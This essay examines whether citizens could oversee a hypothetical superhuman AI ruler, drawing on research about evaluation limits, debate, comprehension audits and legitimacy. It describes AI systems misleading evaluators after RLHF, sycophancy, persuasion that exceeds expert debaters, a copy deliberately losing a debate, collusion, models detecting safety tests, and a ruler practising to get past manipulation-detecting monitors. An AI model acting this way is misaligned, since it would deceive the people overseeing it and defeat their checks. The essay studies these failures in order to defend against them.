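Citizens would also have to repeat the process whenever a new version of the ruler took over. If each version helped check the next, and each handover had a 10% chance of a failure that citizens couldn't reverse, they would have less than a 50% chance of still being in control after seven handovers.

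### Evaluators who can't keep up

Professional evaluators already have trouble measuring the most capable AI systems. METR, an organisation that tests such systems, estimates the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. To measure such systems properly, METR would need harder tasks and skilled people who could spend days or weeks completing them to establish how long they take.

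An exam that is too easy can show that a system is very capable, but not how capable. Citizens trying to set a threshold for an AI ruler would have the same problem, because they would know that it could deliver at least 18 but not whether it could deliver 100.

For mathematicians, the problem is instead how much there is to read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), an article in The Next Web. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take nearly 30 years.

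A modest computer program can check the formal proofs in minutes or hours, even when a far more capable system wrote them. The program checks only that a proof is valid, so someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. A ruler could use such a proof to show that its budget added up, or that its benefit rules treated identical applicants identically, but not that it had the right definition of "identical" or that the budget was good for the country.

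### Governing without an answer key

The researchers in these experiments could check their judges' verdicts because they already knew the right answers. Questions about a government's performance rarely have known answers. Even long after a reform, economists can only estimate how many jobs it created, so citizens who used debates to judge reforms wouldn't find out how often the debates misled them.

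Citizens could measure indirectly how often a panel that hears AI debates reaches the right answer. An independent office could run randomised trials of policies in some regions and keep the results secret until AI systems had debated the policies in front of a citizens' panel. If the panel was right in 70 of 100 debates, its true accuracy would probably be between about 61% and 79%. Citizens could then decide how far to trust it on untested questions, but they would have to assume that it was about as reliable on those. That assumption is doubtful, because a trial can settle whether a job subsidy works within two years but not whether a banking law will prevent a crisis thirty years later.

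They would also have to find a suitable opponent for the ruler. An equal opponent is easy to find in an experiment, where the same model usually argues both sides. A copy of the ruler could argue against it, but if the ruler had goals of its own, the copy would share them and might deliberately lose. A system from another developer would be safer as long as the two didn't collude. But it might be less capable, and a judge could then mistake the ruler's greater skill for a better case. Training can make this worse if it rewards a system for convincing its judges, since the system may learn to mislead them.

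Some of the most important questions have no correct answer. If two systems debated how much the pensioners' loss should count against the new jobs, citizens might learn something, but nobody could test whether the debate had made their judgments more accurate. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments of this kind from their guarantees.

### Allowing only policies that people understand

Citizens could avoid some of these problems by forbidding the ruler to adopt policies that nobody else understands. AI companies face a similar choice, because AI now writes most new code at several of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors regularly test whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it.

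The auditors would choose a piece of work, study it, and then question the people responsible at short notice, like examiners at a thesis defence. Those people could use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. Between them, they would have to explain how the work was designed, what it does, how it can fail and what the results were. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until they could. Individuals wouldn't be punished for failing, since punishment would encourage them to hide what they didn't know.

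A government could apply the same rule to human officials. Before the tax reform took effect, treasury staff would have to explain to outside auditors, in their own words, why employment should rise, which households would lose, what assumptions the forecast was based on and what evidence would show that the reform was failing. Opposition economists could then argue with people who understood the plan, and citizens would recover some of the expert criticism they lose when a ruler has no peers.

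Random audits would be a good way to detect a general loss of understanding. If officials didn't understand a quarter of the ruler's policies, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one they didn't understand. If they didn't understand 5%, it would take 90 audits for the same chance. But random audits could easily miss a single dangerous law. If auditors picked 20 laws at random from 200, they would have a 10% chance of examining the dangerous one. They should therefore examine every law that could do serious damage, especially any that would make the ruler harder to remove.

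No AI company has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that the grading standards need work. Officials could also understand a policy's design without knowing the ruler's real reason for choosing it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. Officials might correctly explain how the tax reform would create jobs without ever learning that the ruler chose it over a better one because it helped a particular industry.

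Understanding that a law is harmful is also of little use to officials who can't stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs to recognise when to intervene and have enough control to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

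The obvious cost is that the best policy may be one that nobody understands. Suppose the ruler could raise employment by 6% with such a policy, but by only 4% with one that officials could explain. In a country with 10 million workers, the rule would cost 200,000 jobs. Suppose also that a ruler in bad faith could use the freedom to adopt incomprehensible policies to do damage equivalent to a 10% fall in employment, and that the rule would hold the damage to zero. If *p* is the chance of bad faith, citizens can expect

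6 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*

without the rule, and 4 × (1 − *p*) with it. The rule is better for them if *p* is above one in six. If the damage were equivalent to a fall of 50%, it would be better above one in 26. Citizens don't know *p*, but the calculation suggests requiring comprehension where a bad policy could do the most harm, and being more relaxed about refuse collection.

The rule would also slow the ruler down. If it produced 50 good reforms a year and officials had time to master 10, the other 40 would have to wait. A government could train more officials, and the ruler might teach them very well, but some policies would probably remain too complicated for anyone to learn.

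This calculation leaves out another benefit of the rule. If the ruler were dismissed, a human government could keep many of its policies running because officials would understand them. If that government could deliver 40 a term instead of 10, the ruler would have to deliver more than 40 to stay in office, even if citizens couldn't commit to a higher threshold. Citizens might therefore get more from a ruler limited to comprehensible policies, even though the limit would make it less capable.

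Citizens could also make exceptions. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without really knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients fell asleep and woke up again. Citizens could likewise allow a policy that nobody understood if it did well in an independent randomised trial and was easy to reverse. This might be reasonable for a new way of scheduling hospital appointments, but it would be reckless for a change to the banking system whose harms might take twenty years to appear.

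## What if the ruler influences its judges?

Trials, published forecasts and AI debates all rely on people to make the final judgment. A capable enough ruler might influence that judgment by controlling the data people use, persuading them, or changing what they want.

If the ruler falsifies data, it damages citizens' ability to observe results, which is the first of the five steps to a verdict and the one the later steps depend on. Persuasion mainly affects how citizens decide what caused a result and whether a better one was achievable, because they have little experience of their own to weigh against a good argument. The ruler could also persuade them not to act on an unfavorable verdict. If it changes what citizens want, it damages the standard they use to value results. A wide capability gap alone does little harm to observing and valuing, so a ruler that controlled both data and wishes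 would remove most of the ability to judge that the gap had left citizens.

### Rulers who only need to look competent

*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models a dictator who stays in power mainly by convincing the public that he is competent. Only he and an "informed elite" know whether he is competent. Ordinary citizens have to infer this from their living standards, state propaganda and what the elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him.

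A dictator can pay for better propaganda, censor the media, buy the elite's silence or equip the police. But he has to take the money from taxes or public services, so if he spends too much on his image, citizens will notice that they are poorer and will think less of him.

An incompetent dictator can survive in this model as long as economic shocks aren't too large, and his reputation can improve while living standards fall. Citizens needn't be foolish for this to happen. Suppose that a competent ruler always puts out a convincing account of his success, and an incompetent one can afford to in only 60% of years. Living standards fall in 40% of years under the competent ruler and 50% under the incompetent one. A citizen who sees living standards fall and also hears a convincing account should multiply her odds that the ruler is competent by

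(1 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 1.33

If she starts out 50% confident, she should be 57% confident after one such year and 70% confident after three.

She is right to give the propaganda some weight only because incompetent rulers can't always afford it. An AI ruler might be able to produce a convincing account every year at almost no cost, whether or not it had done well. She would then learn nothing from the account, and three bad years should lower her confidence to 34%. Sensible citizens would therefore ignore an AI ruler's reports about itself, at least when they couldn't check them, but real citizens might not.

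The informed elite is a bigger problem for rulers. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), Guriev and Treisman use the Gallup World Poll to show that highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more critical of their government than other citizens, while in democracies they tend to be less critical. Rulers try to keep these people quiet. Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru paid the main television channels more than $36 million a year to skew their coverage. When Turkey's growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012, the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49.

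Guriev and Treisman think this method of rule eventually fails as countries develop. *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020) shows that democracy replaces it once the elite is too large to bribe or censor. An AI ruler that no human could match would reverse that process, because on the hardest questions nobody would know enough to expose it. It might still want to silence people who could expose simpler failures, such as nurses who knew that the hospitals were short of staff.

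### Growth measured from space

Citizens can sometimes use data a government doesn't control to catch it falsifying its results. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official growth figures with the light that satellites record at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake that light.

Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to test whether autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. For example, if 10% more light went with 3% reported growth in democracies and 4% in autocracies, the extra point might be exaggeration. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of the same title. Over 21 years, they would report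 a real increase of 52% as 75%.

Different industries or more light-saving habits in autocracies are unlikely to explain the gap. Martinez allowed for many such differences, and the gap was larger where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so. He also told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocracies don't seem to inflate their trade figures, which other countries can check. The excess is in public investment and government consumption, which are hidden from outside checks, and differences in lighting would hardly produce that pattern. The 35% is an average, though, and doesn't prove that any particular government lied.

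Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that governments might report more honestly if observers routinely corrected their figures using satellite data on night-time lights. An AI ruler that ran the electricity grid could inflate those readings by lighting empty motorways. Citizens would therefore want several sources that the ruler doesn't produce, such as foreign customs records and their own household surveys. They should choose some of these sources only after the period under review has ended.

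A survey can expose a ruler that exaggerates year after year. Suppose the country with 10 million workers has 15 million people of working age, and the ruler reports employment growth of 2.7% when the truth is 2%. The ruler has exaggerated by 70,000 jobs, or just under half a percentage point of the working-age population. A random sample of about 33,000 people would measure the employment rate to within half a point, so it could easily miss the lie in the first year. If the ruler exaggerated growth by as much every year, the gap would reach about 2.6 points after five years, and a survey of the same size would almost certainly reveal it.

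The people who run the survey need protection. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. A statistics office under an AI ruler would need its own budget, and computers that the ruler couldn't reach.

Citizens can use independent statistics to detect exaggerated results, but a ruler that deliberately does less than it could may not need to exaggerate. It can truthfully report that employment rose by 2% and then persuade citizens that this was a good result.

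### Better than a champion debater

AI systems are already better than human experts at changing minds in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each change in rating with the change after a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

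Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. The debaters included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
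|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

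Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

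Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was saying false things. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This makes it doubtful that citizens would ignore an AI ruler's convincing reports about itself, even if they had good reason to.

### When people live with the results

These participants were giving opinions on policy proposals that most of them had probably spent little time thinking about. A citizen judging a ruler has often lived with its policies for years, and an argument is unlikely to convince her that a bus came if she was waiting for it and it didn't. Martinez says that a catastrophe is hard to hide, as in Venezuela, where people soon saw that things were going badly whatever the government told them.

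The effects had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas people might resist a government they already distrusted.

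Experience protects citizens from persuasion only on questions they can answer from experience. A persuasive ruler could concede everything they had seen for themselves and argue about the rest, such as whether the tax reform had created their jobs. Rhetoric can also change how people judge their own experiences, as it did when Huber, Hill and Lenz's participants judged payments they had received.

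A ruler would also have far more opportunities to persuade people than the experimenters did. It could talk to every citizen each time they renewed a passport or asked about a tax bill, and again in the week before a vote, when it wouldn't matter that the effect would fade by the following summer. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The ruler would also need only a majority, so if 47% of citizens would otherwise vote to keep it, it would have to change the minds of just over 3% of the electorate.

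The experiment with slower AI suggests a fairly easy precaution. A constitution could limit how much the ruler says about its own record, for instance to one published report of 5,000 words a year, and forbid it to discuss the subject in private conversations. Opponents would get the same space. This should help if persuasion depends on the volume of claims, as it seemed to with the systems in the study, but a far more capable ruler might need fewer words to persuade people.

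### Misleading people without meaning to

An AI ruler might mislead its judges even if neither it nor its developers intended to. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first learns to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, training can make those answers more common.

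*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this in two small models, one that answered questions about stories and one that wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the models' training on human feedback, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though hardly more were correct. Among questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task and from 30% to 48% in programming. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

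There is good reason to doubt the story results. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted ratings wasn't given the stories. When they fixed both problems in one version of the task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task. They accept that, in general, training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

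Chandna and colleagues' correction is encouraging for ordinary AI training but less so for an AI ruler. Training improved accuracy when the system could find the right answer and its judge had the information needed to recognise it. Citizens judging a far more capable ruler may be more like the model that had to rate answers about stories it had never read. Even then, the outcome isn't certain, because when the researchers withheld the stories from the judge again but kept the newer model, that model learned very little, and its accuracy didn't fall as its predicted ratings rose.

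### Flattery

Later work has concentrated on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by

e^(β × *r*)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's predicted rating and β is how hard the training pushes towards high ratings. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × *r*) than correcting answers do.

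Suppose that a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and raters score every agreeing answer half a point higher than every correction. With β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 41%. With β = 3, it rises to 66%. The raters' mild preference is the same in both cases, but a higher β means harder training, which makes the model agree more often. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake before training would change much less.

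Shapira and colleagues often found such rating gaps in their experiments, and the gaps changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the ratings of answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. But they define sycophancy as agreement with false beliefs, so somebody has to know which beliefs are false. Citizens can't know this on subjects where the ruler knows more than everyone else.

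People seem to like being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Users still preferred the flattering models, according to The Decoder, and telling them that the response came from an AI didn't reduce the effect.

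A ruler trained on approval might tell citizens that their opinions on immigration or pensions were wise, and citizens would reward it. It might also back down too easily when questioned. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may treat a person's question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. If a parliamentary committee challenged the ruler's flood plan and the ruler changed it, members couldn't tell from the change alone whether they had found a mistake or spoiled a good plan.

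Votes can have the same effect as ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win simulated elections. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real voters may differ from simulated ones, but the experiment gives a reason to keep election results and approval ratings out of the ruler's training. Developers could train it on measured outcomes instead, where available. The ruler might still work out what pleases voters, but its developers wouldn't be rewarding it for doing so.

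### Citizens who have learned to want less

A ruler can also earn approval by changing what citizens hope for. Suppose that satisfaction is what people get minus what they expect:

*s* = *y* − *e*

In its first term, the ruler raises incomes by 4%, but citizens expect 5%, so they are disappointed. Over the next ten years, it tells them that growth above 1% is reckless and teaches their children the same, until they expect only 1%. It then raises incomes by 2%. Satisfaction, measured as actual growth minus expected growth, has risen from −1 to +1 percentage points, while the ruler's performance has halved.

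A pollster who compares approval before and after sees a 2-point rise but can't tell what caused it. Approval would rise by the same amount if results improved by 2 points and expectations stayed the same, or in any other case where results rose by 2 points more than expectations did. Polling more people, or polling them more often, measures approval more precisely but doesn't separate the effect of results from the effect of expectations.

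Income statistics would reveal this deception to citizens who still cared about income. But the ruler might also change what citizens cared about, so that they saw the correct figures and no longer minded. If it neglected hospitals and praised stoicism, people might sincerely come to value stoicism. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term adaptive preferences for desires that people adjust to fit what is available, as the fox in the fable does when he can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

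Human rulers have deliberately tried to influence their judges. Guriev and Treisman contrast Hitler and Stalin, who sought to reshape citizens' goals and values through ideology, with newer autocrats, who mostly want to seem competent. The older method took enormous effort. An AI ruler that ran the schools and talked to everyone daily might find it much easier, though there is little evidence either way. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found faded, which suggests that one conversation wouldn't be enough, but we can't infer from this what twelve years of school would do.

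The ruler could influence its judges without planning to. If it tries many school curricula and keeps those whose graduates later report the highest satisfaction, it may end up with curricula that make people easy to satisfy.

Citizens could watch for changes in their standards with what survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. Interviewers describe the same imaginary case every year, such as a patient with a bad cough who waits a week to see the doctor, and ask how good the service is. If 30% call it good in one year and 70% do ten years later, people's standards have fallen, because the patient's wait hasn't changed. Before the ruler takes office, citizens could also write down which results they would regard as failure, and have the statistics office check later whether those results occurred.

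These methods can show that standards have changed, but not whether the change was bad. People might accept a week's wait because they have learned that most coughs get better without treatment, and few people would want voters today to judge hospitals by the standards of 1900. Citizens would have to ask how the change came about, including whether people had heard the opposing arguments and whether standards had also changed in places the ruler didn't govern. If half the country lived under a different AI system and standards there hadn't changed, citizens would have reason to suspect that the ruler had caused the change.

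### An adviser that warns of manipulation

Another AI system could warn citizens when the ruler was manipulating them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people who made four decisions after talking to an AI: whom to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose the weaker job candidate. Half of the conditions included a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send the person private warnings but couldn't block anything.

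The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden reduced its success rate in all four scenarios, although the 19-point reduction in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant. The warden also sometimes warned people about honest advice. The honest AI's success rate fell by 8.6 points, partly because the warden misclassified ordinary discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses as steering.

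Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the ruler manipulates people. If spoiling a piece of honest advice does as much harm as stopping a manipulation prevents, citizens benefit from the warden only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If a successful manipulation does ten times as much harm as a spoiled piece of advice, one in 42 is enough. Citizens might therefore use wardens when the ruler discusses elections or its own powers, but not when it helps somebody fill in a form.

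A warden doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches, which matters if nothing else is as capable as the ruler. In simulations where AI systems also played the people making decisions, manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. But the weak wardens were smaller models from the same companies as the manipulators, and the gap in capability between them was far smaller than the gap between citizens and a ruler that understood things no person did. The ruler would also know that wardens existed and could practise getting past them.

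Citizens would still need a reason to trust the warden. A warden supplied by the ruler would be useless, and one from the ruler's developer might overlook whatever served the developer. A rival company's warden might raise false alarms to get the ruler dismissed. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden could be more suspicious of some value systems than others. It might, for example, flag every argument for higher taxes and none for lower ones. People's impressions of a warden aren't a reliable guide to whether it deserves trust. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, even though it had sometimes steered them away from good advice.

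A warden is easier to vouch for than a ruler, however, because its job is much narrower. An independent office could regularly test it on conversations in which testers had planted manipulation. They could measure how much of it the warden caught, how often it raised false alarms, and whether it treated left-wing and right-wing arguments alike. Since weaker systems seem to work, citizens could use models that developers had published before the ruler existed, which would make collusion with it less likely. Several wardens from different developers would be better still, as long as people didn't start ignoring them.

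The tests would cover only the kinds of manipulation the testers could think of. A warden that reads conversations also can't detect that the employment figures quoted in them are false, or that ten years of school have taught a child to expect very little from a hospital.

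## Can a ruler be legitimate if citizens cannot judge it?

An AI ruler might govern honestly and well even if citizens couldn't confirm it. It isn't obvious that they would then have any duty to accept its decisions. Philosophers call a ruler legitimate if it has a right to rule, which is more than the power to make people obey that even an armed robber has.

One common reason given for accepting laws we dislike is that we can judge the people who made them and vote them out. If citizens can't judge an AI ruler, its right to rule must have another basis.

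### Checks that fail together

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government depend on an assumption that nobody states, because it has always been true. He calls it cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind. A finance minister may know far more than a bus driver, but the driver could follow her reasons given enough time and patience.

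Rost applies this to an AI system with a limited mandate, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People can override or dissolve it and must renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes it tries to do its job. An AI ruler would have much broader powers, so his objections should apply to it at least as strongly.

For the philosopher John Rawls, legitimate political power has to be justifiable by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and citizens can't assess reasons they can't follow. Accountability requires an oversight body that can demand an explanation and tell a good one from a bad one. Freedom from domination requires that citizens can contest what the ruler does, so they must be able to recognise when it has overstepped. All three depend on people's ability to evaluate the ruler, and Rost concludes that they fail together under a radical capability gap.

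Under human government, the checks on those in power can fail separately. A central bank may be vague about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governors, see whether inflation is on target and change who runs it. Suppose three bodies review each decision and each misses 20% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of bad decisions get past all three. But if half of an AI ruler's bad decisions are beyond human understanding, and all three bodies miss those, about 50% get through, and adding a fourth body of the same kind would hardly help.

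Some checks need less understanding than this suggests. A six-year mandate expires whether or not anyone understood the ruler, and Rost himself considers sanctions the most tractable part of accountability, as long as the ruler can't get around them. Citizens could keep the power to dismiss the ruler even if they could no longer use it well.

An obvious objection is that Rost has assumed his conclusion. He took his standards from democratic theory, in which citizens are expected to understand their government, and applied them to a ruler defined as beyond their understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks do well on accountability, for example, while sentencing software does badly on legitimacy. The standards therefore aren't too strict for every institution. But all those institutions have human overseers who could understand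 them, so we can't infer from the results whether a legitimate ruler has to be understandable.

### Hidden reasons and reasons nobody could follow

Rost calls a ruler's reasoning opaque if people lack the tools or permission to see it, and incomprehensible if they could see all of it and still not follow it. His example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It is a simple statistical model, and the only reason outsiders can't inspect it is that its developer treats it as a trade secret. Better tools or disclosure rules can remove opacity, so he thinks only incomprehensibility makes a ruler illegitimate no matter how it is designed.

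He also expects that people will normally be unable to understand the ruler. Its advantage would come from thinking in ways people can't, and it would lose that advantage if it had to reason as they do.

This seems hasty, because a ruler can find a policy in a way nobody could follow and still give a simple justification for it. Suppose it compares ten million ways of evacuating a city before a flood. No person could repeat the search, but the justification for the chosen plan might be that it gets everyone out in four hours while the current plan takes nine, and engineers could check both figures. Rawls asked for reasons that support a decision, and those reasons needn't describe how anyone thought of it. The problem remains for policies with no short justification, such as a budget whose merits depend on thousands of small interactions. Citizens could forbid policies that nobody else understands,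 but they would lose some good ones.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) expects AI to make government easier to scrutinise. He argues that long before AI, the work of American agencies became too technical for courts and Congress to assess. In one case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts now mostly check whether an agency followed the right procedure, and the procedures have become a burden. The government recently took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It received 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation.

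AI could translate such a record into plain language, point out the assumptions that matter most and answer a judge's questions about it. Caputo adds that human officials are opaque too. An examiner who refuses a disability claim may not know her real reasons, and nobody can discover them by examining her brain. Researchers can at least look inside an AI system, though current methods reveal only a little about how large ones work.

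Caputo's case depends on oversight becoming cheaper relative to what it oversees. If an audit of a benefits system costs $1 million, it costs $100 a claim when the system handles 10,000 claims and $1 a claim when it handles a million. He accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the AI systems' complexity. That seems more likely with an AI ruler, which would keep producing new policies that need new audits. He is also writing about AI that helps human agencies and the people who oversee them. He thinks AI can lay out a choice, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access to new drugs, but can't supply the democratic legitimacy needed to make it, whereas an AI ruler would make many such choices itself.

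*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) helps show how far Caputo's tools might reach by describing several kinds of opacity in how people govern AI today. Disclosure addresses trade secrecy. When there is too much to review, as with the more than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised by American regulators, regulators have to choose what to examine, and AI assistants could presumably help them cover more. But neither remedy is enough if a system behaves differently whenever it detects a test, and Rost cites research in which frontier models detected safety evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80%. He rated the arrangements himself, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis because the most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest institutions overseeing them.

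### Better off obeying

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test of legitimacy that citizens might be able to apply without understanding the ruler's reasoning. As Rost describes Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. For example, drivers have reason to avoid collisions, and they do this better by obeying traffic lights than by each deciding who should go first.

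This test compares obeying the ruler with managing without it. The ruler that could deliver 100 but gives citizens only 11 would pass the test, because a human government would give them 10. Citizens could check this more easily than whether the ruler was doing its best, but a ruler could keep for itself most of what it produced and still count as legitimate.

Raz's test leaves open whether citizens have to know that they are better off, or whether it only has to be true. Rost reports that Raz limits the test to cases where people can evaluate the authority's performance independently. There is a case for dropping that limit, because a vaccine protects people who don't know how well it works, and good government might do the same.

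But suppose two countries have AI rulers with identical records. The first ruler's banking policy will prevent a crisis in twenty years, and the second's will cause one. If the truth about a ruler's performance alone matters, only citizens of the first country have a duty to obey their ruler. Yet both groups have the same evidence, so neither can tell which kind of ruler it has. Citizens of the first country would be obeying a legitimate ruler by luck, and would have obeyed the other one just as readily.

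It seems more sensible to require good evidence rather than proof or understanding. Most people have good evidence that vaccines work because they have reason to trust those who ran the trials. Under this standard, a ruler could be legitimate in running the buses but not in regulating banks, and it could earn authority over new subjects as evidence came in. Rost thinks Raz offers the most promising route to legitimacy for AI government, but that this route gets harder as the capability gap widens, because the ruler affects both the comparisons and the measures people would use to judge it.

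### The case from results

A more direct defence of AI rule is that institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government and says nobody should dismiss it.

Suppose a country has 500,000 births a year, four in every thousand babies die before their first birthday, and an AI ruler cuts this to two. If the ruler were removed because nobody can verify its banking policy, and the rate returned to four, about 1,000 more babies would die each year. Most of the people who raised the objection would not lose a child themselves. Citizens may not be able to judge human governments either. American voters, for example, gave presidents no detectable credit for disaster preparedness that saved many times its cost. If a government were legitimate only when its citizens could judge it well, much of existing government would be illegitimate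 too.

This argument is strong when a mistake would be mild and reversible. It is weaker when the ruler might also do something catastrophic that its good results don't predict, because citizens then have to weigh a measurable benefit against a risk they have no way to estimate.

Rost replies that even someone who cares only about results needs an independent standard for judging them and a way to notice when the ruler falls short. This leads to a regress. To evaluate the ruler, citizens need measures of its performance. To know whether those measures are good, they have to understand how each relates to what they value, and perhaps only the ruler understands this well enough. If citizens judge the ruler's schools by test scores, for example, they need to know whether high scores lead to good lives. They could hire an auditor to find out, but the auditor would need the same understanding.

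For some results, though, the regress stops quickly. Parents don't value a baby's survival as a sign of something else, so nobody has to find out what it predicts. The same is true of not being hungry or not being in prison. The regress is a serious problem for indirect measures, such as test scores or bank capital, whose link to what people care about is a technical matter. The case from results is therefore strongest for a ruler whose work produces things people can count and value in their own right. Rost similarly suggests that an AI authority may have to keep to areas where people can assess outcomes.

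### When good results are not enough

According to some philosophers, a ruler could prove that it governed perfectly and still have no right to govern. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone has authority over others because she knows best. A doctor may be right that her patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to lock up his cigarettes.

Rost sees the same distinction in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision on COMPAS. The court allowed judges to consider the program's predictions, but not to let them determine a sentence. Judges could easily follow that rule with a program that one study found no better than untrained volunteers. If a program were far better than any judge, rejecting its advice would always look like a mistake, and judges might stop doing it.

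Estlund's point doesn't rule out the ruler getting authority from something other than expertise. Citizens could vote to appoint it, much as a patient authorises a surgeon whose work she can't assess. Their vote would probably give it some authority, particularly if they could change their minds later. But it wouldn't obviously bind the people who voted no. In a democracy, we can tell the losers that the system treats them as equals. The philosopher Thomas Christiano requires that people be able to see this for themselves, and an AI ruler's citizens might not be able to. For example, pensioners who lost out under a tax reform might be unable to see that they were treated fairly, even if they were.

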